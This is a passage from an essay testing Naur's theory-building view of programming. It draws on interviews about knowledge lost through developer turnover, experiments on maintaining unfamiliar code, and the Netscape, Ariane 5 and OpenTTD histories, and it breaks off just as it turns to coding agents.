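Interviews are a better way to find out what people are missing when a colleague leaves. Robillard's *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice* (2021) reports on interviews with 27 developers and managers at three companies. Seventeen worked in the maintenance department of a multinational that makes software for other businesses. The rest worked at two small companies, one in accounting software and one in online sales. Together they described 41 situations in which their team had lost knowledge because someone left.

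Robillard sorted these departures along three dimensions. One is whether the departure was complete, meaning that the team could no longer get answers from the person. One colleague had died, and others had left and nobody knew how to contact them. At the other extreme, a newly retired man told his old team that he finally had time to write down what they needed to know, and he did so.

It isn't always obvious whether a developer's knowledge is still available after they leave a team. Developers who moved to another team in the same company could still be emailed, but some were too busy to reply for weeks, and others replied that they remembered nothing. Some people also felt awkward about bothering a former colleague, so they never asked questions the colleague might have been happy to answer.

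A departure can also be sudden or expected. At one of the small companies, an executive who knew that a developer was leaving asked him to pick out the past changes relevant to a certain task so they could go through them together. The team then used those changes as a model for later work. A repository alone doesn't show which past changes are good examples. In another case, two weeks' notice was not enough because the code was new and only the person leaving knew it.

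Even a temporary absence, such as a holiday, can cause trouble if a customer reports a problem that nobody else has dealt with. Developers on weekend duty described receiving urgent requests about parts of the software they knew nothing about.

Robillard points out that the truck factor assumes departures are sudden, complete and permanent. That assumption is too pessimistic for most of the situations his interviewees described, in which some help was still available, but it is about right for a team that receives a codebase and can't contact anyone who worked on it. We can learn only so much about such a team from the interviews, because nearly everyone interviewed had colleagues to turn to.

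### Guessing what the author meant

Several people at the multinational said they had to guess what a piece of code was for. One developer found that the original authors had ignored certain things altogether, and wondered whether they had a good reason or had forgotten.

The problem became pressing when a customer complained that the software didn't do what they expected. The maintainers then had to decide whether the software was wrong. They could see from the code exactly what it did, but not what it should do. One maintainer said of a colleague's old work that the team never knew what the right behaviour was. A software architect thought that when a customer's request went beyond the documentation, only the original designer could say whether it was consistent with the design. This judgement is very close to one that Naur said only a programmer with the theory can make.

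New people can lack the author's skill at solving problems with the code, as well as facts the author failed to write down. One developer's colleague, who was about to move to another project, gave a session on how his solution worked. He could explain the overview and some technical points, but not the knack of solving problems with it. A manager said that people generally leave handover sessions believing they understand everything, and discover that they don't when a customer has a problem.

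Guessing was less of an issue outside the multinational, which was the source of all the evidence about it. Someone at one of the small companies was troubled that developers should ever have to guess. At the other small company, reviewers ask for a comment whenever they see code whose purpose isn't obvious. With a rule like that, the invented laboratory's code would probably have had a comment explaining why the loss limit is 12.

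### Documents without their experts

The people Robillard interviewed often had documents, or had heard of some. One couldn't find notes that his boss thought a former colleague had written. Another had lost the recordings of a handover because the company cleaned up the leaver's files. A manager described information scattered across spreadsheets, text documents and recordings in an old format that he wasn't sure how to play. Another suspected that useful documentation was on a different team's server, but had no idea which one.

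In some cases people needed an expert's help to find the document that was meant to replace that expert. Group B had a similar problem with the compiler's documentation. A good index or search tool would solve this in many cases, but it would help less when people don't know what to look for.

Documents that people did find could be out of date or too general to help with a particular fault. Developers gave up on hour-long videos that might contain one useful minute. One manager had written down the steps for running a program without having to carry them out himself. When he finally had to, he struggled to work out what he had meant.

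But documents were sometimes enough. An architect at the multinational said his team had no problem if a document explained the feature, even if it wasn't a formal design document. An executive at one of the small companies could usually answer technical questions by reading the code or looking in the support system. Both disagree with Naur, at least about the questions they had in mind, which were mostly about how existing features work.

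Robillard says that such experiences were in the minority. This doesn't mean that documents usually fail, because before the interviews he had asked people to think of situations where they needed information that few colleagues had, or that had been forgotten or lost. Someone who found the right document in five minutes would have had no reason to remember the occasion. The interviews show many ways documents can fail, but experiments are a better guide to how often they help.

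### Rebuilding the knowledge

When nobody could help and the documents were no use, people worked things out for themselves. After an incomplete handover, one developer spent three or four days, sometimes more than eight hours a day, just finding where a problem was. Another met a colleague every day to study how the software worked. They read the code, ran it step by step, and looked through old incidents to see how the departed expert had solved them. A manager who had started with only an idea of what the software was supposed to do said that his team had rebuilt the knowledge, but had wasted far more time than they would have with the expert there from the start.

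So at least some ordinary company teams do manage revival. One developer said that learning the code on your own takes much longer but is always possible. Another, who took over after the company's only expert in a programming language had left, had to teach himself everything and thought it "wasn't that bad". These statements are hard to reconcile with Naur's claim that revival is strictly impossible, but they fit his milder claim that it is costly.

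How much these findings count against Naur depends on what the rebuilt knowledge was for. Seventeen of the 27 people were maintenance programmers, so their usual task was to find a fault or explain a behaviour to a customer. Knowledge that is good enough for this may not be enough to add something the authors never planned. Nobody checked whether the rebuilt understanding was correct, or what state the design was in a few years later.

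The people rebuilding the programs also had help that is easy to overlook. At the accounting company, people reconstructed a program partly from what they knew about their own business. One executive interviewed accountants and received long, unstructured emails from the original developer. At the multinational, a developer had to consult so many former product owners and other teams that the effort seemed out of proportion to the result, a one-line correction. A team outside the company could hire accountants, but it couldn't ask the former product owners.

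People disagreed about whether recreating lost knowledge was worthwhile. One said it was stressful, took a lot of time and earned little appreciation. Another thought it was the best way to understand something properly, better than relying on documents or colleagues.

### Authors who forget

Some of Robillard's cases that are hardest to reconcile with Naur's theory involve people who had not left. An architect expected that if he emailed a developer about a feature from ten years ago, the developer would not know what he was talking about. A developer asked a colleague for help with the colleague's own work. The colleague looked at it, apologised, and said he didn't remember it at all. The developer could hardly believe that people could forget something they had worked on for years.

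Developers can lose knowledge of a project without changing jobs. At the online sales company, four developers had been working full time on a client's project when the client decided to cut the work to a few hours a month. The company kept the project, and nobody had to hand anything over. The developers later realised that they had forgotten things about the project, which they had never written down because they had been working on it all day.

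By Naur's definition, the scaled-down project should have been alive, since its team had not dissolved. But if the developers forgot enough, the program could die while they were still in charge of it, and they might not realise it until the client asked for something new. A theory seems to stay alive through regular work on the program. Naur's two cases led him to stress a continuous connection with the program, but he left this out of his definition of death.

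Forgetting also affects how we should measure the loss when someone leaves. The authorship score used to calculate truck factors has no term for the passage of time. A developer who wrote a file eight years ago and hasn't looked at it since still counts as its author if nobody else has changed it much and she is still active on the project. The measure of abandoned files doesn't account for time either. A codebase may therefore contain many files that have a nominal author but that nobody remembers, and when those authors leave, the project loses less than these measures indicate.

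Authors probably forget some things sooner than others. Group A's member could still recognise the compiler's structure after ten years. An old author might likewise remember how a program's parts fit together but not why it contains a particular number. If so, authors would first forget the small facts that a comment could have preserved, and a successor who phones the author may still not learn them. If Ana chose the limit of 12 eight years ago and has worked on other things since, she may have to redo the arithmetic like anyone else.

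## Experiments on changing unfamiliar code

Researchers can measure how often documents help new maintainers by asking programmers to make the same change to a program they have never seen and giving only some of them the document being tested. Videos that Elliot Soloway and his colleagues at Yale recorded in the 1980s provide useful background by showing what programmers do with an unfamiliar program when nobody tells them how to read it.

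### Reading everything or only what seems necessary

Littman, Pinto, Letovsky and colleagues (1987), in *Mental models and software maintenance*, watched experienced programmers add to a program that managed personnel records. Some programmers read systematically, tracing how data moved through the whole program before they changed anything. Others read as needed, studying only the parts they expected to change. Only the systematic readers made successful changes.

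The systematic readers had learned how the parts of the program affect one another. The delete command, for example, marks a record as deleted instead of erasing it, and other routines then ignore that record. Someone who reads only the delete command sees the mark, but not everything that depends on it.

Soloway described what seems to be the same research in a talk summarised in NASA's *Proceedings of Eleventh Annual Software Engineering Workshop* (1986). He gave the program's length as 250 lines and reported slightly milder results, in which systematic reading always led to a correct change and reading as needed failed more often than not. He also said that nobody could realistically read a 100,000-line program systematically to add 15 lines to it.

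The programmers chose their own way of reading, so the study can't show that reading systematically caused the success. Better programmers may both read more widely and make fewer mistakes.

A study with a somewhat larger program had different results. In *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension*, Koenemann and Robertson (1991) asked 12 experienced programmers to modify a text formatter of 636 lines. Each had one of four tasks, such as centring the headers and footers, and took between 15 and 44 minutes. None of them read systematically. On average they looked at a fifth of the program's procedures, and they never came across the names of about a quarter. Apart from charts of the program's structure, they treated documentation as a last resort, and many said they had had bad experiences with it.

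The programmers still generally did well, though they missed some interactions between distant parts. Koenemann and Robertson thought that most of these mistakes would have been obvious at once if the programmers had been able to run their changes. So testing can make up for some of the reading that people skip, at least when a mistake makes the program misbehave.

People who read as needed may also end up knowing most of a program after enough changes. In *Direction and Scope of Comprehension-Related Activities by Procedural and Object-Oriented Programmers*, Corritore and Wiedenbeck gave 30 professionals an airline database of about 800 lines and followed them through two sessions, seven to ten days apart. The programmers opened 75 per cent of the files on average during an initial half-hour of study, 46 per cent during the first of two later modifications and 39 per cent during the second.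 Corritore and Wiedenbeck conclude that programmers build up a broad view of a program over time. But programmers can open a file without understanding it, and an 800-line program is small enough for anyone to read in a few hours.

### One intention in several places

*Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension* (Letovsky and Soloway, 1986), part of the Yale research, offers an explanation of what goes wrong. It defines a plan as a technique for carrying out an intention. The lines of a delocalised plan are far apart in the program, so someone who reads any one of them doesn't see what it is for.

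Letovsky and Soloway gave six professional programmers a personnel database of about 300 lines, with documentation that some of them thought better than average. The programmers had to change it so that users could restore a record they had deleted earlier in the same session. Three of the six finished within the 90 minutes allowed.

One programmer used the existing delete command as a template for his restore command. In it he found this line:

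```
NCHNGE = NCHNGE + 1
```

The documentation explained that NCHNGE contains the number of changes to the database during the session. He wondered aloud whether restoring a record was a change, guessed that it was, and kept the line. He had not seen the line in another routine that used the number:

```
IF (NCHNGE .NE. 0) CALL PUTDB(...)
```

When a session ends, the program saves the database only if the count isn't zero. Deleting a record and then restoring it leaves the database unchanged, so the restore command should subtract one from the count. In this programmer's version, the command adds one instead, so the count reaches two and the program saves a database that hasn't changed.

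The mistake does little harm, but it would be hard to catch. A test of the new command that deleted a record, restored it and looked it up would pass. The invented training script has a similar trap, because its loss limit of 12 depends on a vocabulary size set in another file.

Another line in the delete command set a pointer (a number giving a record's location) to zero, and four of the six programmers were visibly puzzled by it. One of them followed the pointer through the code until he found the reason. A more experienced programmer immediately thought of a reason that agreed with the documentation but was wrong. The line stopped a shortcut elsewhere from reusing the deleted record, and because he missed this, his version sometimes searched the database unnecessarily. Like the successors Naur warned about, he had built a coherent theory that didn't match the program.

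Letovsky and Soloway noticed that the documentation gave each variable's role (what it contains) but not its goal (why the program keeps it). They recommended recording both. For NCHNGE, this would mean adding a line to explain that the program uses the count to decide whether to save the database. They also wanted a comment wherever a line changes a variable for a reason other than keeping it up to date, as the line with the pointer does.

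The program would not create more records than its memory could hold, and it also checked for too many records whenever it loaded the file. Letovsky and Soloway call the second check redundant, because the program could never have saved a file that was too big. Nobody noticed this, including the original author, so even an author's theory can have gaps. But the check would matter if somebody later reduced the maximum and loaded an old file. A successor who found the check could not tell whether it was an oversight or a precaution, and would probably leave it alone. Letovsky and Soloway think this is why maintainers keep adding code and seldom remove any.

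### Documents rewritten around goals

Soloway's talk also described an attempt to supply goals for a much larger program. Two programmers had to change a 60,000-line system with a three-foot stack of documentation. Each spent nearly two hours reading, trying to work out what the system and its modules were for. The explanations were in the documentation, but buried among low-level details. The researchers rewrote the first manual to begin with the goals. When they repeated the experiment, the two programmers took 20 minutes to identify the module that needed changing.

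With only two programmers, this is closer to an anecdote than an experiment. If they were the same two as before, which is unclear from the summary, they may also have remembered something from the first attempt. Finding the right module is also only the start of making a change. But if the rewritten manual caused the improvement, group B may have overlooked what its documents discussed partly because they were badly arranged.

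This manual, which explained what each module was for, is also the closest thing in these experiments to a recorded design rationale. The programmers were never told which alternatives the code's authors had rejected, or why.

### Comments that name a pattern

A design pattern is a known solution to a common design problem, with a name that many programmers recognise. In the Observer pattern, for instance, parts of a program register to be notified when some data changes, so that a screen can redraw itself. *Two Controlled Experiments Assessing the Usefulness of Design Pattern Information* (Prechelt, Unger and colleagues, 1997) tested whether it helps to tell maintainers which patterns a program contains.

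The participants were 74 students in Karlsruhe, who wrote their answers on paper, and 22 in St Louis, who used computers. Each student worked on two programs of 360 to 570 lines, a library for tree-shaped data and a phone book. Both programs had thorough comments. For each student, one program also had 10 to 22 extra comment lines that named the design patterns and showed where they were. The researchers varied which program had the extra lines and which one students worked on first.

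| Students and program | Average minutes with pattern comments | Without | Correct solutions with pattern comments | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe, tree library | 58.0 | 52.2 | 15 of 38 | 7 of 36 |
| Karlsruhe, phone book | 51.5 | 57.9 | 17 of 36 | 15 of 38 |
| St Louis, tree library | 52.1 | 67.5 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| St Louis, phone book | 64.1 | 62.7 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 7 |

The comments seem to have improved correctness in one case (the tree library in Karlsruhe) and speed in two (the Karlsruhe phone book and the St Louis tree library). Luck alone would produce a difference as large as each of these about one time in twenty, or fewer than one on average across the table's eight comparisons. The comments probably helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

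In Karlsruhe, the students with pattern comments were slower on the tree library. Prechelt and colleagues explain that the students couldn't run their answers, so those who got it wrong didn't find out and finished early. Among the seven fastest correct students in each group, those with pattern comments were quicker. But only seven students without the comments answered correctly, so this compares all of them with the fastest half of the correct students who had comments.

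A few words can be enough because the reader already knows the pattern. A comment that says "Observer" refers to a model solution of the kind Naur had in mind, and it may be useless to a reader who doesn't know it. The St Louis students had never written an Observer, which Prechelt and colleagues suggest is one reason almost all of them failed on the phone book, with or without the comments. Pattern names also can't explain anything specific to one program, such as the reason for a loss limit of 12.

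### Diagrams and the place of a change

*The Impact of UML Documentation on Software Maintenance* (Arisholm, Briand and colleagues, 2005) reports experiments with diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for drawing the parts of a program and how they work together. In these experiments, 20 students in Oslo and 78 in Ottawa changed two programs of about 300 to 350 lines, which controlled a cash machine and a drinks machine. In Oslo, nine students had diagrams for all their tasks and 11 had none. In Ottawa, every student did two tasks with diagrams and two without, a week apart.

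The Ottawa experiment measured design quality as well as time and correctness. For each task, the researchers worked out which parts of the program a well-designed solution would add or change. They then counted how many of these each student got right, and how many other parts the student changed needlessly. A student could therefore write a correct solution and still get a poor design score for putting it in the wrong place.

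The diagrams made little difference on easy tasks. In Oslo, they helped with the hardest task, which was to make the drinks machine check that it had the ingredients for a drink. Eight of the nine students with diagrams got it right, compared with five of the 11 without. In Ottawa, they didn't help with this task, but they did help with a harder one, which was to let customers make up their own drinks. Half of the students without diagrams failed all 12 tests of the new feature, while the median student with diagrams passed five.

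On that task, students' solutions passed nearly three more tests on average with the diagrams, after adjustment for ability and task order. The diagrams also saved students about 25 minutes, but updating them to match the changed code used up that time. The clearest difference was in design, where 41 per cent of solutions written without diagrams changed at least one part of the program that they should have left alone, compared with none of those written with diagrams.

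These last figures leave out 11 students who had diagrams but didn't hand in updated versions. Several told the researchers they had mostly gone back to reading the code. Leaving these students out makes the diagrams look better if those who ignored the diagrams also found the task hardest, although the remaining groups had similar grades. The results for all the students also favor the diagrams. No solution with diagrams had more than one misplaced change, while one without them had ten. The published version, *The impact of UML documentation on software maintenance* (2006), claims benefits only for complex tasks and after some practice.

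*A realistic empirical evaluation of the costs and benefits of UML* (2008) found that diagrams also helped professionals working on a real system. Those with diagrams scored 54 per cent higher for correctness. They took 14 per cent longer, because they had to keep the diagrams up to date, and their designs were 7 per cent better, but both differences could easily have been due to chance. On the first task, however, their designs were 56 per cent better. Perhaps the programmers without diagrams learned the design from the code as they went along. If so, the diagrams helped people understand sooner what they could have worked out anyway.

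Ordinary text also helps. Arisholm and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which maintainers with a specification, a design document, a test report and a user manual needed about 20 per cent less time to understand how to do their tasks. The most skilled maintainers gained the most, which is a reason to doubt that documentation can substitute for good engineers. In a pilot experiment with 21 students, Leotta, Ricca and colleagues (2013) found that more accurate documents increased the number of correct tasks per minute by 15 per cent. These benefits therefore depend on somebody keeping the documents up to date, and the people Robillard interviewed often found that nobody had.

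### What this does to Naur's claim

Naur thought that only someone with a program's theory could tell a change that extends the design from one that spoils it. In the Ottawa experiment, students who had never met the program's authors were better at telling these apart when they had design diagrams. This suggests that documents can convey some of the theory. The diagrams were fairly ordinary, like those a team might have at the end of the design phase, so the result doesn't depend on unusually good documentation.

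But Naur could accept much of this. He never said that documents were useless, and the hard part of his claim is about what even the best documents can't convey. Nobody in these experiments could talk to the programs' authors, so we can't compare learning from documents with learning from authors. The programs were also so small that a determined reader could rebuild most of the theory from the code in an afternoon. In a program a thousand times longer, documents could be more useful, because they could save people from reading so much code, or less useful, because nobody could find the right page.

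The people who prepared these experiments also had an advantage over a departing team, which has to guess what its successors will want to do. Prechelt and colleagues deliberately included tasks where they expected knowledge of the patterns to help.

Finally, most of the work lasted only hours, and even the longer experiment with professionals ended long before patches could build up as they did in group B's compiler. Prechelt and colleagues mention early evidence that pattern comments may slow the decay of a design, but they give no figures.

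### A direct test

To test Naur's claim, researchers would have to compare written knowledge with personal guidance over time. They could start with eight programs of perhaps 20,000 lines, each written by a team of three who agree to stay on. Each team would document its program as fully as possible, including the alternatives it had rejected, without knowing what changes people would later request.

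The researchers would then give copies of each program to four teams:

- The authors would keep one copy and continue to work on it.
- A team of newcomers would work alongside the authors for two months and then lose contact with them.
- Another team of newcomers would get the code, tests, change history and all the documents, and spend the same two months studying and practising on their own.
- The remaining newcomers would have two months with only the code and its tests.

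The experimenters would assign newcomers to teams at random. For the next year, all four teams would receive the same requests in the same order. The requests would come from the program's users, so the authors couldn't have written their documents with those requests in mind.

Hours worked and hidden tests would measure speed and correctness. Structure is harder to judge fairly because the authors would prefer their own design. The researchers could give each team's final code to programmers who had seen none of the versions, ask them all to add one more feature, and record how long they took to do it correctly. If a team's changes had ruined the structure, these programmers would need more time.

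Suppose these programmers took 40 hours with the authors' version and 45 with the version from the team the authors had guided. If the version from the team that had only documents took 90 hours, Naur would be largely right. If it took 50, the documents would have conveyed most of what mattered for extending the program. If every version took 90 hours instead, a year of changes would have damaged the structure no matter who made them.

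Repeating the measurement every three months would show whether the gap between the authors and the team with documents was growing or shrinking. It should grow if patches pile up as Naur expected, and shrink if the team with documents is gradually building a good theory of its own.

The experiment would need 32 teams of three people for 14 months, or 112 person-years, not counting the time to write the programs. That may be why researchers have mostly used students and short programs. A company with many similar products could run a cheaper version whenever it moved them to new teams, by randomly assigning each team to spend two months with either the old developers or the documents.

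## Cases of programs cut off from their makers

The histories of individual programs can show what happens to a large program over years, which experiments lasting a few hours can't. Three such programs turned out very differently. Netscape released its browser's source code, but few outsiders worked on it, and the project soon replaced the browser's core. Engineers reused navigation software from one rocket in another and lost the second rocket. A programmer rebuilt a computer game without its source code, and other people have kept extending it.

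### Netscape opens its browser

In January 1998 Netscape announced that it would publish the source code of Communicator, its web browser and mail program, which was losing users to Microsoft's Internet Explorer. The company hoped programmers everywhere would help develop the next version. *Freeing the Source* (Hamerly, Paquin and Walton, 1999) describes how staff prepared the code. It included more than 75 modules from other companies, and staff had to ask each owner for permission to publish. Engineers removed some of these modules, everything that depended on Java, and all the cryptography and the code that called it. They also edited the comments. On 31 March Netscape released about 1.5 million lines.

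Outsiders therefore had less to work with than Netscape's own programmers. They never received the mail code, and Eric Raymond, a writer on open source, adds in *Epilog* (2000) that for more than a year nobody could build the program without a licence for Motif, a commercial library.

Jamie Zawinski, an early Netscape programmer who had helped found the open-source Mozilla project, resigned after the project's first year. In his resignation letter, quoted in Festa (1999), he wrote that about a hundred full-time Netscape developers and about thirty part-time outsiders had contributed. Zawinski thought the project should have shipped a browser within six months, but it still had not shipped one. In *The Mozilla Project*, Mitchell Baker recalls that at the start only Netscape's employees knew the code well enough to take an active part in developing it.

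The outsiders did make some useful contributions. One wrote a parser for XML, a format for structured text, and another sent in 60 bug fixes. A parser is almost a separate program, and most bug fixes are small, so people could do this work without knowing much about the browser's design. Naur would have expected this of people without the theory.

But outsiders had other reasons to stay away. According to Chalmers, Zawinski complained that Netscape had published a huge, barely started project instead of working code, so a volunteer who fixed a fault had no finished browser to use the fix in. Netscape was also developing a new layout engine, the part of a browser that positions everything on a page, so any time outsiders spent learning the old engine that summer was wasted. Only four weeks after the release, Everingham (1998), in *New Layout*, set out a plan for sharing modules between the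 new engine and the published code.

### Replacing the core

On 26 October 1998 Brendan Eich, Mozilla's technical leader, announced in the project's *development roadmap* (1998) that coordinated work on the old layout engine would stop at once. He also retired the old front ends, which drew the browser's windows and menus. People who made websites wanted the browser to rearrange a page as its parts arrived, follow the standard rules for styling pages, and let scripts change a page through a standard interface. Eich wrote that these features had been hard to add to the old code. The Web Standards Project (1998), a group of web developers, had been petitioning for the new engine for a month, so the pressure to replace the old one came from its users as well as from programmers who disliked it.

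Baker describes the old code as several generations old and patched repeatedly, until it got in the way of new work. That sounds like group B's compiler after ten years, except that Netscape had never handed its browser over to outside programmers.

Baker says that the rewrite eventually spread to almost all of the browser and mail program, and compares it to remodelling a house, where fixing one problem leads to another. The project released Mozilla 1.0 in June 2002, three years and eight months after Eich's announcement, and the much more successful Firefox in November 2004.

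On the project's 15th anniversary, Eich named two parts that had survived. One was the engine that runs JavaScript, the language he had created at Netscape, so this part still had its author. The other was a library that hides the differences between operating systems. Naur could cite the engine as a living part of a dying program, but both parts had fairly clear boundaries, which would have made them easy to keep whoever was in charge.

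### Whether to rewrite

Naur advised organisations to discard the text of a dead program and let a new team start afresh. Joel Spolsky took the opposite view in *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (2000), an essay on his website Joel on Software, with Netscape as his main example. He described a two-page function that only has to display a window but has gained extra lines that nobody can explain. He said these lines are bug fixes. One makes the function work when the computer is short of memory, and another deals with a user who pulls out a floppy disk while the program is reading it. Each fault took weeks of real use to discover, and the fix may be only two characters long.

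A new team could write a tidy version in half a page that would pass every test they thought of but fail when somebody pulled out a disk. The old function handles that case correctly, even if none of its current owners know it. Spolsky is right that code can preserve this kind of knowledge after everyone has forgotten it.

Spolsky's alternative to rewriting is less convincing. He recommends moving code around carefully and improving the boundaries between modules, as his colleagues on a project called Juno did for several months without introducing new bugs. But they were rearranging their own program. Strangers rearranging the two-page function would need to know which of its lines had to stay together, and Spolsky says nobody knows what those lines are for. He also warns that a company that rewrites a program probably no longer has the team that wrote it and so will repeat most of the old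 mistakes, but the same inexperienced team would have to do the careful rearranging.

The value of an old bug fix depends on what it fixes. All of Spolsky's examples concern facts about the world, such as what users do with floppy disks, which a new program will also have to deal with. Other fixes only work around faults in the old program. If a layout engine keeps two records of an image's width, and someone has added six lines to keep them consistent, those lines are worthless to an engine that keeps one record. Code patched for years contains both kinds of fix, and a successor can't always tell them apart.

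Naur's advice to discard the old code and start again is most persuasive when people want something that the old structure makes difficult, as web developers did in 1998. Bug fixes would not have given Netscape's old engine a design suited to their demands. But Naur was writing about dead programs, and by his definition Netscape's browser was alive because about a hundred people were working on it, so he could have opposed that rewrite without contradicting himself.

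The two men also had different costs in mind. Spolsky worried about a company that has nothing new to sell while it rewrites its product. Lou Montulli, one of the browser's original programmers, agreed with him and gave the rewrite as a major reason for resigning, as Spolsky reported in *Netscape Goes Bonkers* (2000). Spolsky put the cost at three years. When he wrote that, only 25 months had passed since Eich's announcement, but the project needed another 19 to produce Mozilla 1.0, so if anything his figure was too low. Eich himself says that a near-total rewrite is usually a big mistake for anyone with a product on the market, and that this one hurt Netscape but helped Mozilla. (The new engine had faults of its own. Eich recalls that the team spent years removing unnecessary layers of abstraction from it.)

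Programmers can replace old code without discarding it all at once. Landley (2007), in *Reply to "Things You Should Never Do, Part I"*, notes that Linux kernel developers tend to rewrite old code by evolving it into new code. Microsoft once began to rewrite Word from scratch while other programmers kept working on the old version. When the rewrite failed, Spolsky says, the company still had something to ship. A team can also run the old and new programs side by side and compare their results. The team would then recover some of the forgotten bug fixes without having to understand the old code.

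### Ariane 5 and a number that was too large

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, it swerved, broke up and exploded. In its report that July, the inquiry board, chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the failure to software that had worked well on the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's position and movement. Part of it aligned the system's instruments before launch. On Ariane 5, the alignment served no purpose after lift-off, but it continued for about 40 seconds of flight. During that time, the software calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's sideways speed, and converted it from a 64-bit number into a signed 16-bit one, which can't be greater than 32,767. Ariane 5 followed a different path from Ariane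 4 and built up sideways speed about five times as fast, so the value exceeded that limit some 30 seconds after lift-off.

The conversion failed, and the system reported a fault and shut down its processor, as its designers had specified for any such error. The designers had been thinking of random hardware failures, after which a backup unit could take over. But the backup was running the same software on the same data and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a course error that did not exist.

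The original engineers had identified seven variables that might become too large for such a conversion, and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because they wanted to use no more than 80 per cent of the computer's capacity and believed that these variables either had physical limits or had a large margin of safety. This was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4, but not on Ariane 5.

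The board found that the source code contained no justification for the decision. The partners had agreed on it at several contractual levels, but the board concluded that the volume of documentation had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. A comment beside the conversion would have given reviewers a better chance of finding it, but might not have been enough, because the partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's requirements. Reviewers could have learned from the comment that the variable had to stay small and still had no reason to expect it to grow too large.

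The reason for continuing the alignment into the flight was also out of date. On earlier Arianes, the countdown might stop a few seconds before launch, after the system had switched to flight mode. Keeping the alignment going for 50 seconds let the crew restart the countdown without a long delay. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and didn't need this feature. The engineers kept it for commonality with the earlier rockets, and the board presumed they had thought it unwise to change software that worked.

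Reusing old code, as Spolsky advises, was disastrous here. The alignment code acquired a fatal bug without anybody editing it, because engineers reused it in a faster rocket, although Spolsky says that code doesn't acquire bugs by sitting on a hard drive. If Ariane 5's engineers had written their own alignment code, they would have had no reason to keep it running after lift-off, so for this function, having the old code was worse than having none. The same isn't true of the whole navigation system, since a rocket can't fly without one and newly written software would have had faults of its own.

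The organisations that had made the original decisions were still involved in Ariane, so the loss of the authors did not cause the accident. An assumption can go unnoticed while the people who made it are still at work, if nobody asks them the right question. Someone who has the code but no authors to ask is in a worse position, even if they only want to run it. They need to run it in the conditions it was written for, and they may not know what those conditions were.

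### A game rebuilt from its machine code

*Transport Tycoon Deluxe* is a 1995 computer game in which the player builds railways, roads and airports and tries to make money from them. Chris Sawyer wrote it largely by himself and did not publish the source code. In 2003 a Swedish programmer, Ludvig Strigeus, set out to reconstruct the game from the version sold to customers. He released the result, OpenTTD, in 2004, and volunteers have been developing it since.

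Strigeus had the game's machine instructions but not its source code, so he had no comments, no history of changes and none of the names that Sawyer had given to the parts of the program. It helped that Sawyer had written the game mostly in assembly language, in which each line corresponds closely to a machine instruction. A tool that turns machine instructions back into text therefore produces something fairly close to what Sawyer had typed. Strigeus worked out what the instructions did and rewrote them in C, which is much easier to read and change.

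Besides keeping the game working, the volunteers have added online multiplayer and maps with up to 256 times the area of the original, and in 2010 they released a version that no longer needed Sawyer's graphics and sounds. They have also reorganised the program. The reconstructed code stored each square of the map as a few bytes whose individual bits had different meanings for a road, a station or a field. The developers wrote down what every bit meant and gradually added functions with readable names for accessing them. This is the reverse of what happened to group B's compiler, whose structure got worse as strangers added to it.

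Nobody has measured the quality of OpenTTD's design, but its developers were still adding substantial features in 2024, twenty years after the first release. By ordinary standards, they have revived and extended the original game without its author's help. Naur's claim that nobody can re-establish a program's theory merely from its documentation might still hold, since Strigeus had the program itself rather than a set of documents. The case counts more against Naur's practical advice, which would have meant discarding the old program text and designing a new transport game.

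Being able to observe the original game probably helped OpenTTD's developers most. Anyone could run it next to the copy and see whether a train slowed down on the same hill. OpenTTD can also load games saved in the original, which gave the developers thousands of ready-made tests. Ariane's engineers had no such reference, because Ariane 5 had never flown.

The game's purpose was also stable. The developers aim to stay as close to the original as they can while adding to it, and the original doesn't change, whereas a browser has to handle whatever people put on the web next. In Lehman's terms, the first task was close to implementing a fixed specification, which was the old game. Unforeseen demands came later, when people already understood the code.

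Many of the people involved were already experts. Players had spent years learning how the game behaved in unusual situations. Since the 1990s, some of them had been developing TTDPatch, a program that altered the original game as it ran, which required them to find out which instructions controlled what. Strigeus had earlier helped to start ScummVM, a project that makes old adventure games run on new computers. These people didn't know why Sawyer had written the program as he did, but they already knew what it was for.

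The volunteers also had no deadline, and their mistakes did little harm. Version 1.0 came six years after the first release, a wait that a company with customers could hardly have accepted. If a volunteer misunderstood a line of code, a train took the wrong track and somebody reported it. A team that revives software for a bank or a rocket has to get it right much sooner.

### What single cases can establish

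OpenTTD had all of these conditions, so they are hard to rank from its success alone. A program with observable behaviour but no expert users, or one with expert users but a tight deadline, would show which condition in each pair mattered more. Failures would be just as useful, but people who give up on reconstructing an old game seldom write about it. OpenTTD shows that strangers can revive and extend a program of moderate size, but not how often they succeed.

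Spolsky's examples have the opposite bias, since he was collecting disasters. One of them may not be a rewrite. He says the software company Borland made Netscape's mistake when it bought a program called Arago and tried to turn it into a database for Windows. That sounds more like adapting somebody else's code, in which case it could equally show how hard inherited programs are to extend.

The causes are also clearer in some cases than in others. Ariane's investigators had only one flight to study, but they recovered the inertial units from the wreckage, read their memory and reproduced the failure in simulations, so there is little doubt about what happened. Nobody can test what would have happened if Netscape had gone on repairing its old layout engine. The company might have kept its users, or it might have lost them to Microsoft anyway with a worse browser.

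## Coding agents as readers of code they did not write

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs programs in a loop to complete a software task. It usually has minutes or hours to learn a program, while the volunteers who revived *Transport Tycoon Deluxe* had years. It starts each session with no memory of earlier ones except what a person or a tool saved as text, and it can't ask the program's authors questions. If the theory of a program exists only in people, agents should fail at changes that depend on it. When an agent succeeds at such a change, it must have got enough of the theory from the text.

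Agents get some help from outside the text. Their models are trained on an enormous amount of public code, including many of the standard solutions that Naur thought programmers rely on. Agents can also run the program and see what it does. Human successors have both advantages too, so the test is still valid, but a success shows what a widely read programmer with a working computer can learn from the text.

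### Two views of where the theory is

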